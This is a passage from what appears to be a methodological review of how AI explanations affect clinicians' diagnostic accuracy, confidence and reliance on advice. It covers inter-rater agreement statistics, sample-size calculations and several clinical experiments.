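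The same thing happens with real data. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, describe two examiners who checked dogs' eyes for a defect that would rule out breeding. They agreed on 53 of 60 left eyes (88%), but kappa was only 0.18 because nearly all the dogs passed. When Kowalska and colleagues altered the data so that passes and failures were about equally common but the number of disagreements stayed the same, kappa rose to 0.77.

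A low kappa of this kind can be a useful warning, even though it can look like a mathematical quirk. In the example, at least one clinician objected to 11 of the 100 explanations, but both objected to only one. Kowalska and colleagues suggest reporting agreement separately for each answer, which here gives 95% for "reasonable" and 17% for "unreasonable". If the ratings are meant to catch bad explanations, the 17% matters more than the 90% overall agreement.

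For three or more raters, researchers often use Fleiss' kappa. They calculate the share of rater pairs that agree on each case, average it over all cases, and correct for chance as before. If five clinicians split 4–1 on a case, 6 of the 10 pairs agree, and if they split 3–2, only 4 do. Researchers commonly call values of 0.41–0.60 "moderate" and 0.61–0.80 "substantial", on a scale that *A VISION Substudy of Reader Agreement on 68Ga-PSMA-11 PET/CT Scan Interpretation* sets out. Kowalska and colleagues consider such cut-offs somewhat arbitrary, and *Measuring agreement among several raters* notes that every kappa-like measure can be low even when agreement is high.

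Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

This agreement measure works with any number of raters, even if some answers are missing. It also suits ordered scales, because researchers can count a 1 against a 5 as a bigger disagreement than a 4 against a 5.

For elicited probabilities and other numerical answers, the usual statistic is the intraclass correlation. It is the share of the variation in the answers that comes from real differences between cases:

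ICC = variance between cases / (variance between cases + variance between raters on the same case)

If the variance is 300 between patients and 100 between clinicians judging the same patient, the intraclass correlation (ICC) is 300 / 400 = 0.75. If the patients were more alike, with a variance of 50, the ICC would fall to 50 / 150 = 0.33, even though the clinicians disagreed no more than before. Researchers should also say which version of the ICC they used, because if one doctor's answers are always 10 points higher than another's, the gap lowers an ICC for absolute agreement but not one for consistency.

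### How repeatable a consensus is

An agreed answer looks firm, but a different panel might have agreed on something else. Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021), in *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, tested this with 1,100 chest X-rays. Two separate panels of three radiologists read each image. The radiologists first answered alone, then discussed their disagreements online without knowing who their colleagues were. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha between two individual radiologists, between the two panels' majority votes, and between the panels after discussion:

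| Finding | Individuals | Majority votes | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Airspace opacity | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Fluid in the lungs | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.33 |

Discussion resolved 88% of the disagreements within a panel in two rounds, but it often did little to bring the two panels closer together. It helped most with fractures and fluid. Radiologists who had missed a broken rib usually accepted it as soon as a colleague pointed it out. Deciding whether a faint shadow counts as a nodule is more a matter of judgement, and discussion made the panels agree slightly less about nodules. In one case, one panel concluded that a lung had collapsed and the other concluded that it had not. A study with only one of these panels would have reported a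 consensus without revealing the dispute.

Even the same panel can reach a different consensus on a second reading. In *Repeatability of radiographic assessments for feline hip dysplasia* (Ball, Uhlhorn and colleagues, 2022), three veterinary radiologists graded 196 cat hips twice. A quarter of the majority grades changed between readings. All three radiologists independently gave the same grade to 93 hips the first time. They were unanimous again on only 66 of these, and they gave six of those 66 a different grade than before.

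In a before-and-after study, a panel's agreed score may change after an explanation partly because of ordinary variation. Researchers can estimate that variation only by having a panel score some cases twice without an explanation in between.

### Reliability and validity

Agreement among experts is evidence that a measurement is reliable, meaning that others who repeat it get similar results, but it doesn't show that the measurement is valid, meaning that it measures what it is supposed to. Ball and colleagues warn that experts may agree because they are all equally wrong. Clinicians learn from the same textbooks and often train in the same hospitals, so they may well share mistakes. In the study by Morgan and colleagues, for example, practitioners typically overestimated the chance of pneumonia. Adding more such practitioners would make their average estimate more stable but no closer to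 the truth.

An explanation can lead experts to agree on a wrong answer. Suppose five radiologists are split 3–2 on whether a lung is collapsed, and the AI then shows them all the same convincing heat map. All five now say it is collapsed, so the share of pairs who agree rises from 40% to 100%. If the model was reacting to a chest drain and the lung has already re-expanded, all five are now wrong, where before only three were. Researchers therefore can't treat greater agreement after an explanation as evidence that the explanation helped.

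Defenders of agreement statistics can argue that a score can't be valid unless raters agree. If two clinicians rate the same explanations for coherence and their ratings are unrelated, at least one of them isn't measuring coherence. In test theory, the correlation between a score and the thing it measures can't exceed the square root of the score's reliability, so a reliability of 0.25 limits the correlation to at most 0.5.

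The reply is sound for judgements about the explanation, with two qualifications. First, the average of several clinicians' ratings can be reliable even when individual ratings are not. If one clinician's ratings have a reliability of 0.25, the average of nine clinicians has a reliability of 9 × 0.25 / (1 + 8 × 0.25) = 0.75, provided their errors are independent. Second, and more importantly, clinicians can differ in how uncertain they are about the same case. A specialist may be sure of a diagnosis that baffles a trainee, and both may be describing their own uncertainty accurately. The better test of reliability for a measure of uncertainty is therefore whether the same clinician gives similar answers when nothing has changed.

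### Label entropy in a stroke rehabilitation study

*Enhancing Clinician Decision-Making via Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Expert Fusion for Stroke Rehabilitation* (Ahmed and Rikakis, June 2026) shows how much apparent uncertainty can depend on what experts are able to record. The researchers recruited 105 stroke survivors to perform arm exercises, each of which therapists scored from 0 to 3. The researchers then used a statistical model to estimate how uncertain the correct score was, given the therapists' ratings, and expressed this uncertainty as entropy in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). The maximum entropy for four possible scores is 1.386 nats.

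| How therapists scored the exercise | Entropy of the score (nats) |
|---|---|
| One therapist, standard protocol | 0.459 |
| Two therapists, recordings from several angles | 0.147 |
| The same, with separate scores for each phase of the movement | 0.036 |
| The full model, including faults in movement quality | 0.004 |

The model estimated an entropy of only 0.004 nats for the overall score, which means almost no uncertainty. Entropy was still 0.093 nats for the phases of movement and 0.292 nats for the yes-or-no ratings of movement quality, which is 42% of the maximum for a yes-or-no question. Therapists could therefore agree that an exercise deserved a 2 but remain unsure what was wrong with the movement. AI explanations address the reasons behind an answer, so a study that measures only how sure clinicians are of the final answer could miss most of the uncertainty an explanation might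 reduce.

The fall from 0.459 to 0.004 nats is in the model's uncertainty, not the clinicians'. Nobody asked the therapists for probabilities, and the enrichment added therapists, camera angles and more detailed forms, not AI explanations. An average of 0.004 nats is roughly what the model would produce if it assigned 99.95% probability to its chosen score every time, yet two trained therapists gave different scores on 124 of 904 exercises (13.7%). The model can use the detailed ratings to choose between conflicting scores, but its certainty is only as reliable as its assumptions about how the ratings relate to each other.

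The same AI system reached 87.4% accuracy when trained on the enriched labels, compared with 78.6% when trained on standard labels from one therapist. The enriched labels were therefore more predictable, which is some evidence that they captured something real, although labels containing a consistent shared error would be predictable too.

### When experts disagree about the right answer

For the 124 exercises on which the therapists disagreed, Ahmed and Rikakis's system always matched one therapist's score, but picking one of the two therapists' scores at random would have done the same.

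Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (January 2026) show in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* that this problem distorts comparisons between experts and AI. They assume that if three of five radiologists say a finding is present, another radiologist with similar training will agree with that majority 60% of the time. When researchers use the majority as the reference standard, a competent radiologist should therefore score about 60% on such cases and close to 100% on cases where all five agree. A coin toss would score 50% on both.

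To check this, they used 500 chest X-rays that five radiologists had labelled, and compared three other radiologists with several AI models. These are the accuracy figures for spotting medical devices such as tubes:

| Votes of the five radiologists | X-rays | Other radiologists | Google's Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 345 | 98% | 72% |
| 4–1 | 105 | 90% | 77% |
| 3–2 | 50 | 67% | 62% |

The radiologists were far better than the model on cases with a clear answer, but most of their lead disappeared on cases that split the panel. A test set with many contested cases could therefore make a weak model appear to perform as well as experts.

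The radiologists and Gemini 3 had similar overall F1 scores for detecting an enlarged heart, 0.68 and 0.66. F1 combines the share of true findings a reader catches with the share of the reader's positive calls that are correct. On the unanimous cases, the radiologists scored 0.70 and Gemini 3 scored 0.35. This larger gap is uncertain because only about six of the 162 unanimous X-rays showed an enlarged heart.

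An uncertain reference standard can also hide the benefit of an explanation. Even if an explanation leads clinicians to the right answer in every case, researchers will count those answers as errors wherever the panel voted 3–2 and the minority was right. Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each level of agreement. Dropping the contested cases would be a mistake in a study of uncertainty, because those are probably the cases where clinicians are least sure and an explanation can help most. A biopsy or later follow-up, where available, avoids the problem.

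### How many clinicians a study needs

If 20 clinicians each judge 10 cases, the 200 answers aren't independent. One clinician's answers tend to resemble each other, because some clinicians are cautious and barely change their probabilities, while others follow the AI every time. Answers about the same case are also alike. For example, if a heat map lands exactly on a nodule, almost everyone who sees it will become surer. The two eyes of one dog aren't independent either, and Kowalska and colleagues warn that ignoring such links makes results look more precise than they are.

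Statisticians correct for this with a design effect, the factor by which clustering increases the number of answers a study needs. If each clinician gives m answers and the intraclass correlation among one clinician's answers is ρ,

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Suppose researchers randomise clinicians to see either an AI prediction alone or the prediction with an explanation, and compare the average change in their probabilities. The changes have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between the groups at the usual 5% significance level. If all answers were independent, each group would need

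2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 20² / 5² ≈ 251 answers.

If each clinician judges 10 cases and ρ is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. Each group then needs 251 × 2.8 ≈ 703 answers, or 71 clinicians, for a total of 142 clinicians. Giving each clinician more cases helps only a little. With 40 cases each, the study would still need 56 clinicians per group, and no number of cases could bring that below 51.

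*A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 31 studies of explanations in clinical decision support. Samples typically had fewer than 25 clinicians, with a median of about 16. Only nine studies had at least 30 participants, and the largest had 116. A study that divided 16 clinicians into two groups and had each clinician judge 10 cases could reliably detect only differences of about 15 percentage points or more. In such a study, an explanation that moved clinicians' probabilities by 5 points would probably appear to have no effect.

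That calculation leaves out the similarity between answers about the same case. If researchers want to know about explanations in general, and not just the ten they happened to choose, they need to allow for both kinds of clustering. When every clinician judges every case, the design effect for an overall average is

1 + (cases − 1) × ρ for clinicians + (clinicians − 1) × ρ for cases

With 20 clinicians, 10 cases, and correlations of 0.2 and 0.1, this comes to 1 + 1.8 + 1.9 = 4.7, so the 200 answers carry about as much information as 43 independent ones. Recruiting more clinicians could never raise that number above 100, because there would still be only ten cases.

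A study needs fewer clinicians if each one judges cases both with and without the explanation. In the example with 10 cases each, clinicians could judge five each way, with the researchers varying which cases came with an explanation. This would cancel out a clinician's general tendency to change her judgments a lot or a little, so about 41 clinicians would be enough instead of 142. With 20 cases each, about 21 would be enough. These figures assume that the explanation affects every clinician equally. If it helps some and misleads others, the study needs more clinicians, and adding cases can't make up for having too few.

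## What experiments with clinicians have found

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026) provides the best recent evidence that an AI explanation can improve diagnoses. Each of the 101 US radiologists in the experiment saw advice in only one format, except for a control group that had no AI. The researchers chose 20 cases from an image quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, each with a short description of the patient and one or two CT or MRI scans. The radiologists typed in a diagnosis, and the researchers counted only fully correct answers. The advice came from GPT-4, an old language model by the time of the experiment, and the researchers left its mistakes in.

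Radiologists who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation were 5.0 percentage points more accurate than the control group, and those who saw a list of five possible diagnoses were 2.5 points more accurate. Neither difference was statistically significant. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than the control group. Some of that gain came from the diagnosis itself, so the effect of the reasoning is the 7.2-point difference between this group and the one that saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2 points).

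Even the 7.2 points may partly reflect better predictions, because asking a language model to reason step by step also changes its answers. GPT-4 got 16 of the 20 cases right when it reasoned and 15 when it gave only a diagnosis. One extra correct answer could raise the radiologists' accuracy by as much as 5 points, even if they ignored the reasoning.

The researchers checked this in two ways, with different results. They first kept only the cases on which the AI was equally right or wrong in every format. On these cases, radiologists got 94.0% right with the reasoning, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the diagnosis alone, and the reasoning had no significant benefit. This check had little statistical power because it left out the cases on which advice made the most difference. The researchers then kept every case and adjusted for whether the AI's diagnosis and explanation were correct,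 and the advantage of the reasoning remained significant. The reasoning probably helped, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

The reasoning was also longer than the plain diagnosis, averaging 189 words against 63. Length alone can't explain the result, because the list of five was even longer and helped least. The researchers suggest that a list of named diagnoses can discourage doctors from thinking of others. They add that lists may work better with models more accurate than GPT-4, whose first choice in the list was right in only 13 of the 20 cases.

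The article reports no measure of the radiologists' confidence, so we can't tell whether the format that made them more accurate also made them more confident. They rated the AI as similarly helpful in all the groups that had its advice. That is understandable, since each radiologist saw only one format. But researchers who relied on these ratings would have concluded that the format made no difference.

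### Ten clinicians and the age of a fetus

*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) measured both accuracy and confidence at three stages. Nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar estimated the age of a fetus from an ultrasound image of its head. Each judged 65 images alone, then with the AI's estimate, then with an explanation as well, with at least a day between stages. The explanation showed parts of earlier images that the model had found similar, with heat maps marking the matching regions.

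The clinicians' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the predictions, and to 14.3 with the explanations. Their average confidence rose from 3.18 to 3.33 and then to 3.39 on a five-point scale. The explanations had a statistically significant effect on confidence but not on error.

The explanations raised confidence by only 0.06 points, about a tenth of a standard deviation, while the improvement of 1.4 days was about a quarter of one. The results are therefore weak evidence that explanations made people more confident without improving their performance. The smaller effect reached significance because the researchers evidently tested the 650 individual ratings from each stage. (They report a p-value far below 0.001 for the predictions' effect on confidence, and their test can't produce a value that low from averages for ten people.) Because only ten people gave those ratings, the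 evidence is weaker than the p-values suggest.

The effect of explanations also varied widely between people. Six participants improved, by up to 7.1 days, and four got worse, by up to 4.6 days. Because the ten results vary so much, the true average effect could be anything from an improvement of about 4.5 days to a worsening of about 1.7 days.

The participants' comments help explain the spread. One whose error fell by 7.1 days said the explanations showed which area the model was looking at. Another complained that the heat maps and boxes often had nothing to do with the image, and this person's error barely changed. A third, put off by poor explanations, lost interest in the AI's predictions and stopped revealing them. This participant lost the benefit of good predictions, and their error rose by 4.4 days.

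Nothing that Nicolson and colleagues knew beforehand, such as age or clinical experience, predicted which participants would benefit from the explanations. But participants who afterwards called the explanations helpful had tended to improve more (correlation 0.74). Participants may have found it easier to judge whether the explanations helped because, unlike the radiologists, they had done the task both with and without them.

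Confidence also changed differently in the two groups. Participants who found the explanations helpful gave fewer middling ratings of 3 and more ratings of 2 and 4. They may have been using the explanations to separate their good estimates from their doubtful ones. This benefit would not appear in an average, because the rises and falls cancel out. Nicolson and colleagues think the other participants may have felt surer only because they were doing the task for the third time.

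The explanations did not significantly change how far participants moved towards the AI's predictions. The average weight of advice was 0.65 with predictions alone and 0.71 with explanations. Agreement with "I trust the algorithm" fell from 3.3 to 3.0 out of 5, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Explanations for melanoma diagnoses

An earlier study with many more participants is often cited as evidence that explanations raise confidence. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), Chanda, Hauser and colleagues asked 116 clinicians to distinguish melanomas from harmless moles in about 15 images each. The clinicians worked alone at first, then with the AI's diagnosis, then with its explanation too. The explanation named features that dermatologists look for, such as grey patterns or white lines, and outlined them on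 the image.

Clinicians' average accuracy rose from 66.2% to 72.3% with the AI's diagnosis, and to 73.2% when the explanation was added. The final rise of 0.9 points was not significant. With the explanation, 52 clinicians did better, 34 did worse and 30 did the same. But confidence was on average 12% higher with the explanation than with the diagnosis alone, and trust in the AI was 18% higher.

The 12% figure overstates the change, because the average confidence rating rose only from about 7.5 to 7.8, or less than 4%. Chanda and colleagues probably averaged the percentage changes for individual images, which gives extra weight to rises from low ratings. If a clinician's rating goes from 4 to 8 on one image and from 8 to 4 on another, the changes of +100% and −50% average +25%, although her average rating is still 6.

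The explanations may not account for all of the rise in confidence. The clinicians learned how certain the AI was only in the last phase, when they also saw the explanations. In that phase, they were slightly more confident when the AI was certain (7.82) than when it wasn't (7.69). They were also judging the images for the third time, as in the fetal-age study.

The accuracy result doesn't rule out a benefit from the explanations. The p-value of 0.34 implies that their average effect could be anything from a loss of about 1 point to a gain of about 3, a range that includes the 2.8-point gain in the study of 76 dermatologists described earlier.

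Chanda and colleagues also tested whether clinicians trusted the AI more when its reasons matched their own. In the first phase, the clinicians had picked the features behind their own diagnoses, so the researchers could measure how much these overlapped with the AI's. When the clinician and the AI agreed on the diagnosis, trust rose with the overlap, but the correlation was only 0.087, so the overlap accounted for less than 1% of the variation in trust.

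### Separating explanations from repetition

In the insulin study by He and colleagues, confidence and accuracy improved together. Eight clinicians chose doses for the same 40 patients in three stages, at least a week apart, without being told that the patients were repeated. Their average error, measured against doses chosen by a panel of three specialists, fell from 1.14 units to 1.01 with the AI's dose and to 0.89 with an explanation. Their confidence rose from 7.18 to 7.79 and then to 8.49 out of 10.

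In the insulin study, the explanations accounted for about half of the total improvement in accuracy and half of the total rise in confidence. In the fetal-age study, they accounted for about 15% of the improvement in accuracy and nearly 30% of the rise in confidence. The insulin figures are uncertain, however, because only the total fall in error was significant, and neither the AI's dose nor the explanation had a significant effect of its own.

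In all three studies, the explanation came last, and no group saw the prediction a second time without one, so some of the gain in confidence could come from repetition. Sümer, Huber and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*. Thirty-one medical geneticists first looked at photographs of 18 faces without help and decided whether each person had one of five genetic syndromes or none. On a second look, 18 of the geneticists saw the AI's probabilities alone, and the other 13 also saw a heat map and scores for regions such as the eyes and mouth.

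Accuracy rose by 5.6 points in the group that saw only probabilities and by 3.1 points in the group that also saw explanations, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Averaged over all the images, confidence rose by about 0.18 points on a five-point scale without explanations and 0.22 points with them. Most of the rise in confidence would therefore have happened without explanations. The study was small, and these averages combine images the AI got right with images it got wrong, a distinction that matters a great deal for confidence. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that explanations caused the whole rise in confidence in the three-stage studies.

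### Acceptance of advice on blood products

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision* (2025) tested which explanations make clinicians more willing to accept AI advice. The participants were 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before operations. They made decisions before and after seeing the AI's advice, with six written cases for each of three formats: the result alone, the result with a SHAP chart, and the result with a SHAP chart and a clinical interpretation. The researchers varied the order of the formats.

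Clinicians accepted the advice most when it came with both SHAP and a clinical interpretation. The average weight of advice was about 0.5 with the result alone, 0.6 with SHAP, and 0.7 with SHAP and the interpretation. Trust, satisfaction and usability ratings also rose, and clinicians who gave higher ratings tended to accept more of the advice.

The comparison with the result alone separates the effect of the explanations from that of the prediction, but acceptance measures persuasiveness, not whether patients would have received more suitable amounts of blood. The results also don't show how well an interpretation would work without a SHAP chart, because the two always appeared together.

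Clinicians rated their agreement with the statement "I felt very confident using the system", which was the closest the study came to measuring confidence. Average agreement rose from 2.75 out of 5 with the result alone to 3.30 with SHAP and 3.49 with the interpretation. Like the similar item in the review of 82 healthcare studies, this one measured how clinicians felt about the software, not how certain they were about how much blood a patient needed.

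### When AI made cases seem harder

For some decisions, researchers can't measure accuracy because nobody knows the right answer. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues studied such decisions in intensive care. Twenty-four clinicians chose fluids and blood-pressure drugs for four patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each clinician had no AI for the first patient, a written AI recommendation for the second, a recommendation with a SHAP chart for the third, and a chart ranking five possible treatments for the fourth.

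After each decision, the clinicians rated the difficulty of the case from 1 to 7. Ratings were 1.08 points higher with the ranked treatments than with no AI. They were 0.79 points higher with the SHAP chart, but this difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that the explanations gave clinicians more to think about, especially when the AI's reasons didn't match their own. One senior doctor described spending extra mental energy working out why the AI had relied on a kidney test instead of the pressure in the patient's veins.

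The explanations may not be the only reason the cases seemed harder. The comparison is with no AI at all, so the recommendation itself may have contributed. The researchers deliberately chose patients for whom the AI's recommendation differed from common practice, and a conflicting recommendation gives a clinician good reason to find a case difficult. They also presented the four conditions to everyone in the same order, so fatigue could have had an effect.

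The study's findings also depended on how clinicians were asked about their confidence. When they rated their confidence in each treatment choice, the ratings did not differ significantly among the four conditions. When they rated how much the AI had affected their confidence, the SHAP chart scored 1.08 points higher than the written recommendation alone, and the difference was highly significant. The second question asks about change in retrospect, so it has the weaknesses described earlier. Clinicians who liked the chart may have credited it with a change that does not appear in their confidence ratings.

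Explanations had little visible effect on the decisions. The clinicians chose the AI's treatment about 42% of the time when they saw its recommendation, with or without a chart explaining it, compared with 33% when they had no AI. But half of them accepted some parts of the recommendations and rejected others, for example by giving the fluids but postponing the drug, so a simple count of agreement leaves out some of the AI's influence.

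### Confidence and accuracy compared

The table separates the effect of the prediction from the further effect of the explanation ("n.s." means not statistically significant):

| Task | Clinicians and cases | Change with the prediction | Further change in accuracy with the explanation | Further change in confidence with the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology diagnosis | 101 radiologists, 20 cases | Accuracy +5.0 points (n.s.) | Step-by-step reasoning: +7.2 points; list of five: −2.5 points (n.s.) | Not reported |
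| Fetal age | 10 clinicians, 65 images | Error −7.8 days; confidence +0.15 out of 5 | Error −1.4 days (n.s.) | +0.06 out of 5 |
| Melanoma | 116 clinicians, about 15 images each | Accuracy +6.1 points | +0.9 points (n.s.) | Reported as +12%; average rating up about 0.3 |
| Insulin dose | 8 clinicians, 40 patients | Error −0.13 units (n.s.); confidence +0.61 out of 10 | Error −0.12 units (n.s.) | +0.70 out of 10 |
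| Genetic syndromes | 31 geneticists, 18 faces | Accuracy +5.6 points; confidence +0.18 out of 5 | −2.5 points (n.s.) | About +0.04 out of 5 |
| Blood products | 63 clinicians, six cases per format | Weight of advice about 0.5 | Not measured; weight of advice up by about 0.1 with SHAP and 0.2 with the interpretation | Confidence in using the system: +0.55 with SHAP and +0.74 with the interpretation, out of 5 |
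| Sepsis treatment | 24 clinicians, four patients | No significant change in confidence | No known right answer | No significant change |

Explanations significantly raised clinicians' confidence in the fetal-age and melanoma studies. The estimated effect on accuracy was also favourable in both, but not statistically significant. The estimate for accuracy in the insulin study was favourable too. None of these experiments showed that explanations made clinicians more confident but clearly less accurate on average, though some individuals did become less accurate.

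Part of the gap between confidence and accuracy may be statistical. A diagnosis is either right or wrong, so a clinician's score on 15 images can change by several points through luck. Her confidence ratings probably vary less. A study may therefore detect a small rise in confidence but miss a small gain in accuracy, even when both are real.

Confidence ratings also can't show whether a rise in confidence was justified. Elicited probabilities could, because they can be compared with accuracy. In the melanoma study, clinicians' accuracy went from 72.3% with the prediction to 73.2% with the explanation. If they had been 75% sure of their diagnoses on average with the prediction and 80% sure with the explanation, their overconfidence would have grown from about 3 points to about 7, even though their accuracy improved slightly.

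Explanations appear more successful in reviews of the wider literature. Din and colleagues report that trust or confidence rose in 24 of the 33 assessments in their review (73%), and that performance improved in 23 of 34 studies (68%). But some of these gains came mainly from the AI's predictions, not the explanations. In the experiment with 35 neurosurgeons, which the review cites as an example of improved performance, nearly all the gain came with the AI's prediction, before the heat map appeared.

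### Why the results differ

Clinicians seem to benefit more from explanations in terms they already use. None of the participants in the fetal-age study had used heat maps to analyse images before. Sonographers normally estimate a fetus's age by measuring it, so an explanation based on resemblance to other scans gave them little they could check. The melanoma explanations named features that dermatologists already look for, and the blood-product advice was more persuasive with a clinical interpretation than with a SHAP chart alone.

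Familiarity alone doesn't make an explanation helpful, though. Doctors routinely list possible diagnoses, yet the list of five was the least helpful format in the radiology trial. Step-by-step reasoning may have helped more because it gave the radiologists specific claims to check against the scan. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) describes an experiment by Prinster and colleagues that fits this idea, in which explanations that pointed to features of the patient's own X-ray improved accuracy more than explanations based on prototypes. The fetal-age explanations also relied on prototypes, but the tasks are too different for a firm comparison.

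Evidence is inconsistent on whether explanations help experienced clinicians more or less than inexperienced ones. In the insulin study, accuracy improved significantly among the four junior clinicians but not among the four senior ones. In the melanoma study, clinicians with more experience of dermoscopy, the magnified examination of skin, gained slightly more from the explanations (correlation 0.2). Those who rarely used dermoscopy were the most accurate group with the AI's diagnosis alone, but their accuracy fell the most when explanations were added. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a review of 45 studies, found that experienced clinicians may gain less from AI support, but not consistently.

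One possible reason is that predictions and explanations help different people. A novice can benefit from a prediction just by following it. *From algorithm performance to clinical value in AI-assisted skin cancer diagnostics* cites a trial in which AI assistance raised accuracy among trainees from outside dermatology from 30.7% to 54.7%. But clinicians can benefit from an explanation only if they know enough to judge it. Someone who rarely uses dermoscopy may not recognise the grey patterns the AI has outlined. The insulin explanations mostly concerned blood sugar and previous doses, which even junior doctors understand. This account fits both studies, but neither was designed to test it, and four clinicians per group is very few.

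Physicians' experience with AI may affect their confidence separately from their experience with patients. In *When Do Physicians Trust AI*, an experiment with written cases, physicians who had used AI before were more likely to say that the AI's result had improved their confidence in the final decision. The amount of information displayed did not significantly affect their confidence.

Seniority doesn't seem to protect clinicians from persuasion. In the blood-product study, the weight of advice among senior faculty rose from 0.34 with the result alone to 0.73 with the clinical interpretation. Among residents, it rose from 0.51 to 0.73. Only about 11 of the participants were faculty members, so the difference between the groups with the result alone may be due to chance.

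Accuracy also depends on how good the AI is compared with the clinicians. In the fetal-age study, the model's average error was 9.4 days. Participants who had its predictions were still off by 15.7 days, so copying them would have cut their error by another 6.3 days. The melanoma model was 81% accurate on its test images, compared with 72.3% for the clinicians who used it. In the radiology trial, GPT-4 did better on its own than any group of radiologists.

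In all three studies, then, an explanation could have improved average accuracy just by leading clinicians to follow the AI more often. The 7.2-point gain from step-by-step reasoning could have happened this way, or because the reasoning helped radiologists recognise when the AI was wrong, and average accuracy alone doesn't show which.

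## Tests with wrong advice: separating persuasion from help

Researchers have to include cases that the AI gets wrong, and report those results separately, to find out whether an explanation helps clinicians judge the AI's advice or just leads them to follow it more often. A helpful explanation makes clinicians more willing to accept right advice and less willing to accept wrong advice, while a merely persuasive one makes them more willing to accept both.

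### Studies that showed only correct predictions

If the AI is right in every case, help and persuasion have the same effect. Tekkesinoglu and Pudas (2024), in *Explaining graph convolutional network predictions for clinicians*, tested explanations for a model that classifies people as having normal cognition, mild cognitive impairment or Alzheimer's disease. They showed 11 experts five cases, all of which the model had classified correctly. The experts made their own diagnoses, then saw the model's prediction and explanation. In 71% of the 55 answers, they said that both the prediction and the reasons for it were correct.

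The experts' own diagnoses were wrong in 12 of the 55 answers, and in eight of those 12 the expert then rejected the model's correct prediction. These eight were nearly all the rejections in the study. Tekkesinoglu and Pudas used only cases the model had classified correctly, so an expert who accepted every prediction would have made no mistakes. That choice is reasonable for checking whether the explanations fitted medical knowledge, which was their aim. They acknowledge that the 71% might have been different with misclassified cases, whose explanations "might still look rational".

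Kyrimi, Mossadegh and colleagues (2020), in *An Incremental Explanation of Inference in Bayesian Networks for Increasing Model Trustworthiness*, also selected only patients whom their model had classified correctly. The model, a network of linked probabilities, predicts whether an injured patient will develop coagulopathy, in which the blood fails to clot properly. Sixteen clinicians judged ten patients. Each clinician saw only the prediction for half the patients, and both the prediction and an explanation for the other half.

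The explanations made no significant difference to clinicians' trust and didn't change what they planned to do next. For patients with coagulopathy, clinicians rated the risk higher when they saw an explanation (p = 0.048). The explanation may have helped them, but anything that pushed them towards the model or made them more worried would also have raised the ratings. For patients without coagulopathy, a good explanation should have lowered the ratings, but the p-value for that comparison was 0.98. If the test was one-sided, as the paper's wording suggests, the ratings were higher with the explanation.

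### Comparing right advice with wrong advice

Researchers can measure how much an explanation changes clinicians' confidence in the AI's answer when the AI is right, do the same when it is wrong, and subtract:

discrimination = change in confidence when the AI is right − change in confidence when the AI is wrong

Suppose two systems explain the answers of the same AI, which is right in 80% of cases. Clinicians estimate how likely each answer is to be correct, first after seeing the answer and again after seeing the explanation.

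| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Change when the AI is right | +6 points | +10 points |
| Change when the AI is wrong | +6 points | −10 points |
| Average change | +6 points | +6 points |
| Discrimination | 0 points | 20 points |

Both systems raise confidence by 6 points on average, but only System B helps clinicians tell right advice from wrong. System B would score higher in a study that included only cases with correct advice, but a system that raised confidence by 10 points in every case would score just as well.

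When the advice is wrong, the test has to ask clinicians how confident they are in the AI's answer. If they rate their confidence in their own final diagnosis instead, a rise could mean either that the advice fooled them or that they spotted the mistake and are now rightly surer of their own view.

Clinicians tend to follow right advice more often than wrong advice even without an explanation, because they have medical knowledge. A study with separate groups should therefore measure discrimination between right and wrong advice in each group, and subtract the result for the group that saw only the prediction from the result for the group that also saw explanations.

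An experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows how an average can mislead. Explanations raised the share of decisions in which people relied on the AI appropriately by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But they made people more likely to follow the advice by about as much when it was wrong as when it was right. In one of the comparisons, people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them. Following the AI more often increases appropriate reliance on average if the AI is usually right.

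### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Appropriate reliance means following AI advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Schemmer and colleagues proposed a measure of each in 2023, and *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) gives the definitions. For both measures, people answer alone, see the advice, and answer again.

relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected after right advice / all wrong first answers followed by right advice

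relative self-reliance = right first answers kept despite wrong advice / all right first answers followed by wrong advice

A perfect judge of advice would score 100% both on accepting correct advice and on rejecting wrong advice. Someone who always follows the AI scores 100% and 0%, someone who always ignores it scores 0% and 100%, and someone who tosses a coin scores about 50% on each. Adding the two scores and subtracting 100 points gives a rough measure of discrimination, which is about zero for the last three.

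Both measures leave out cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) explains that those cases don't clearly show whether the person relied on the AI.

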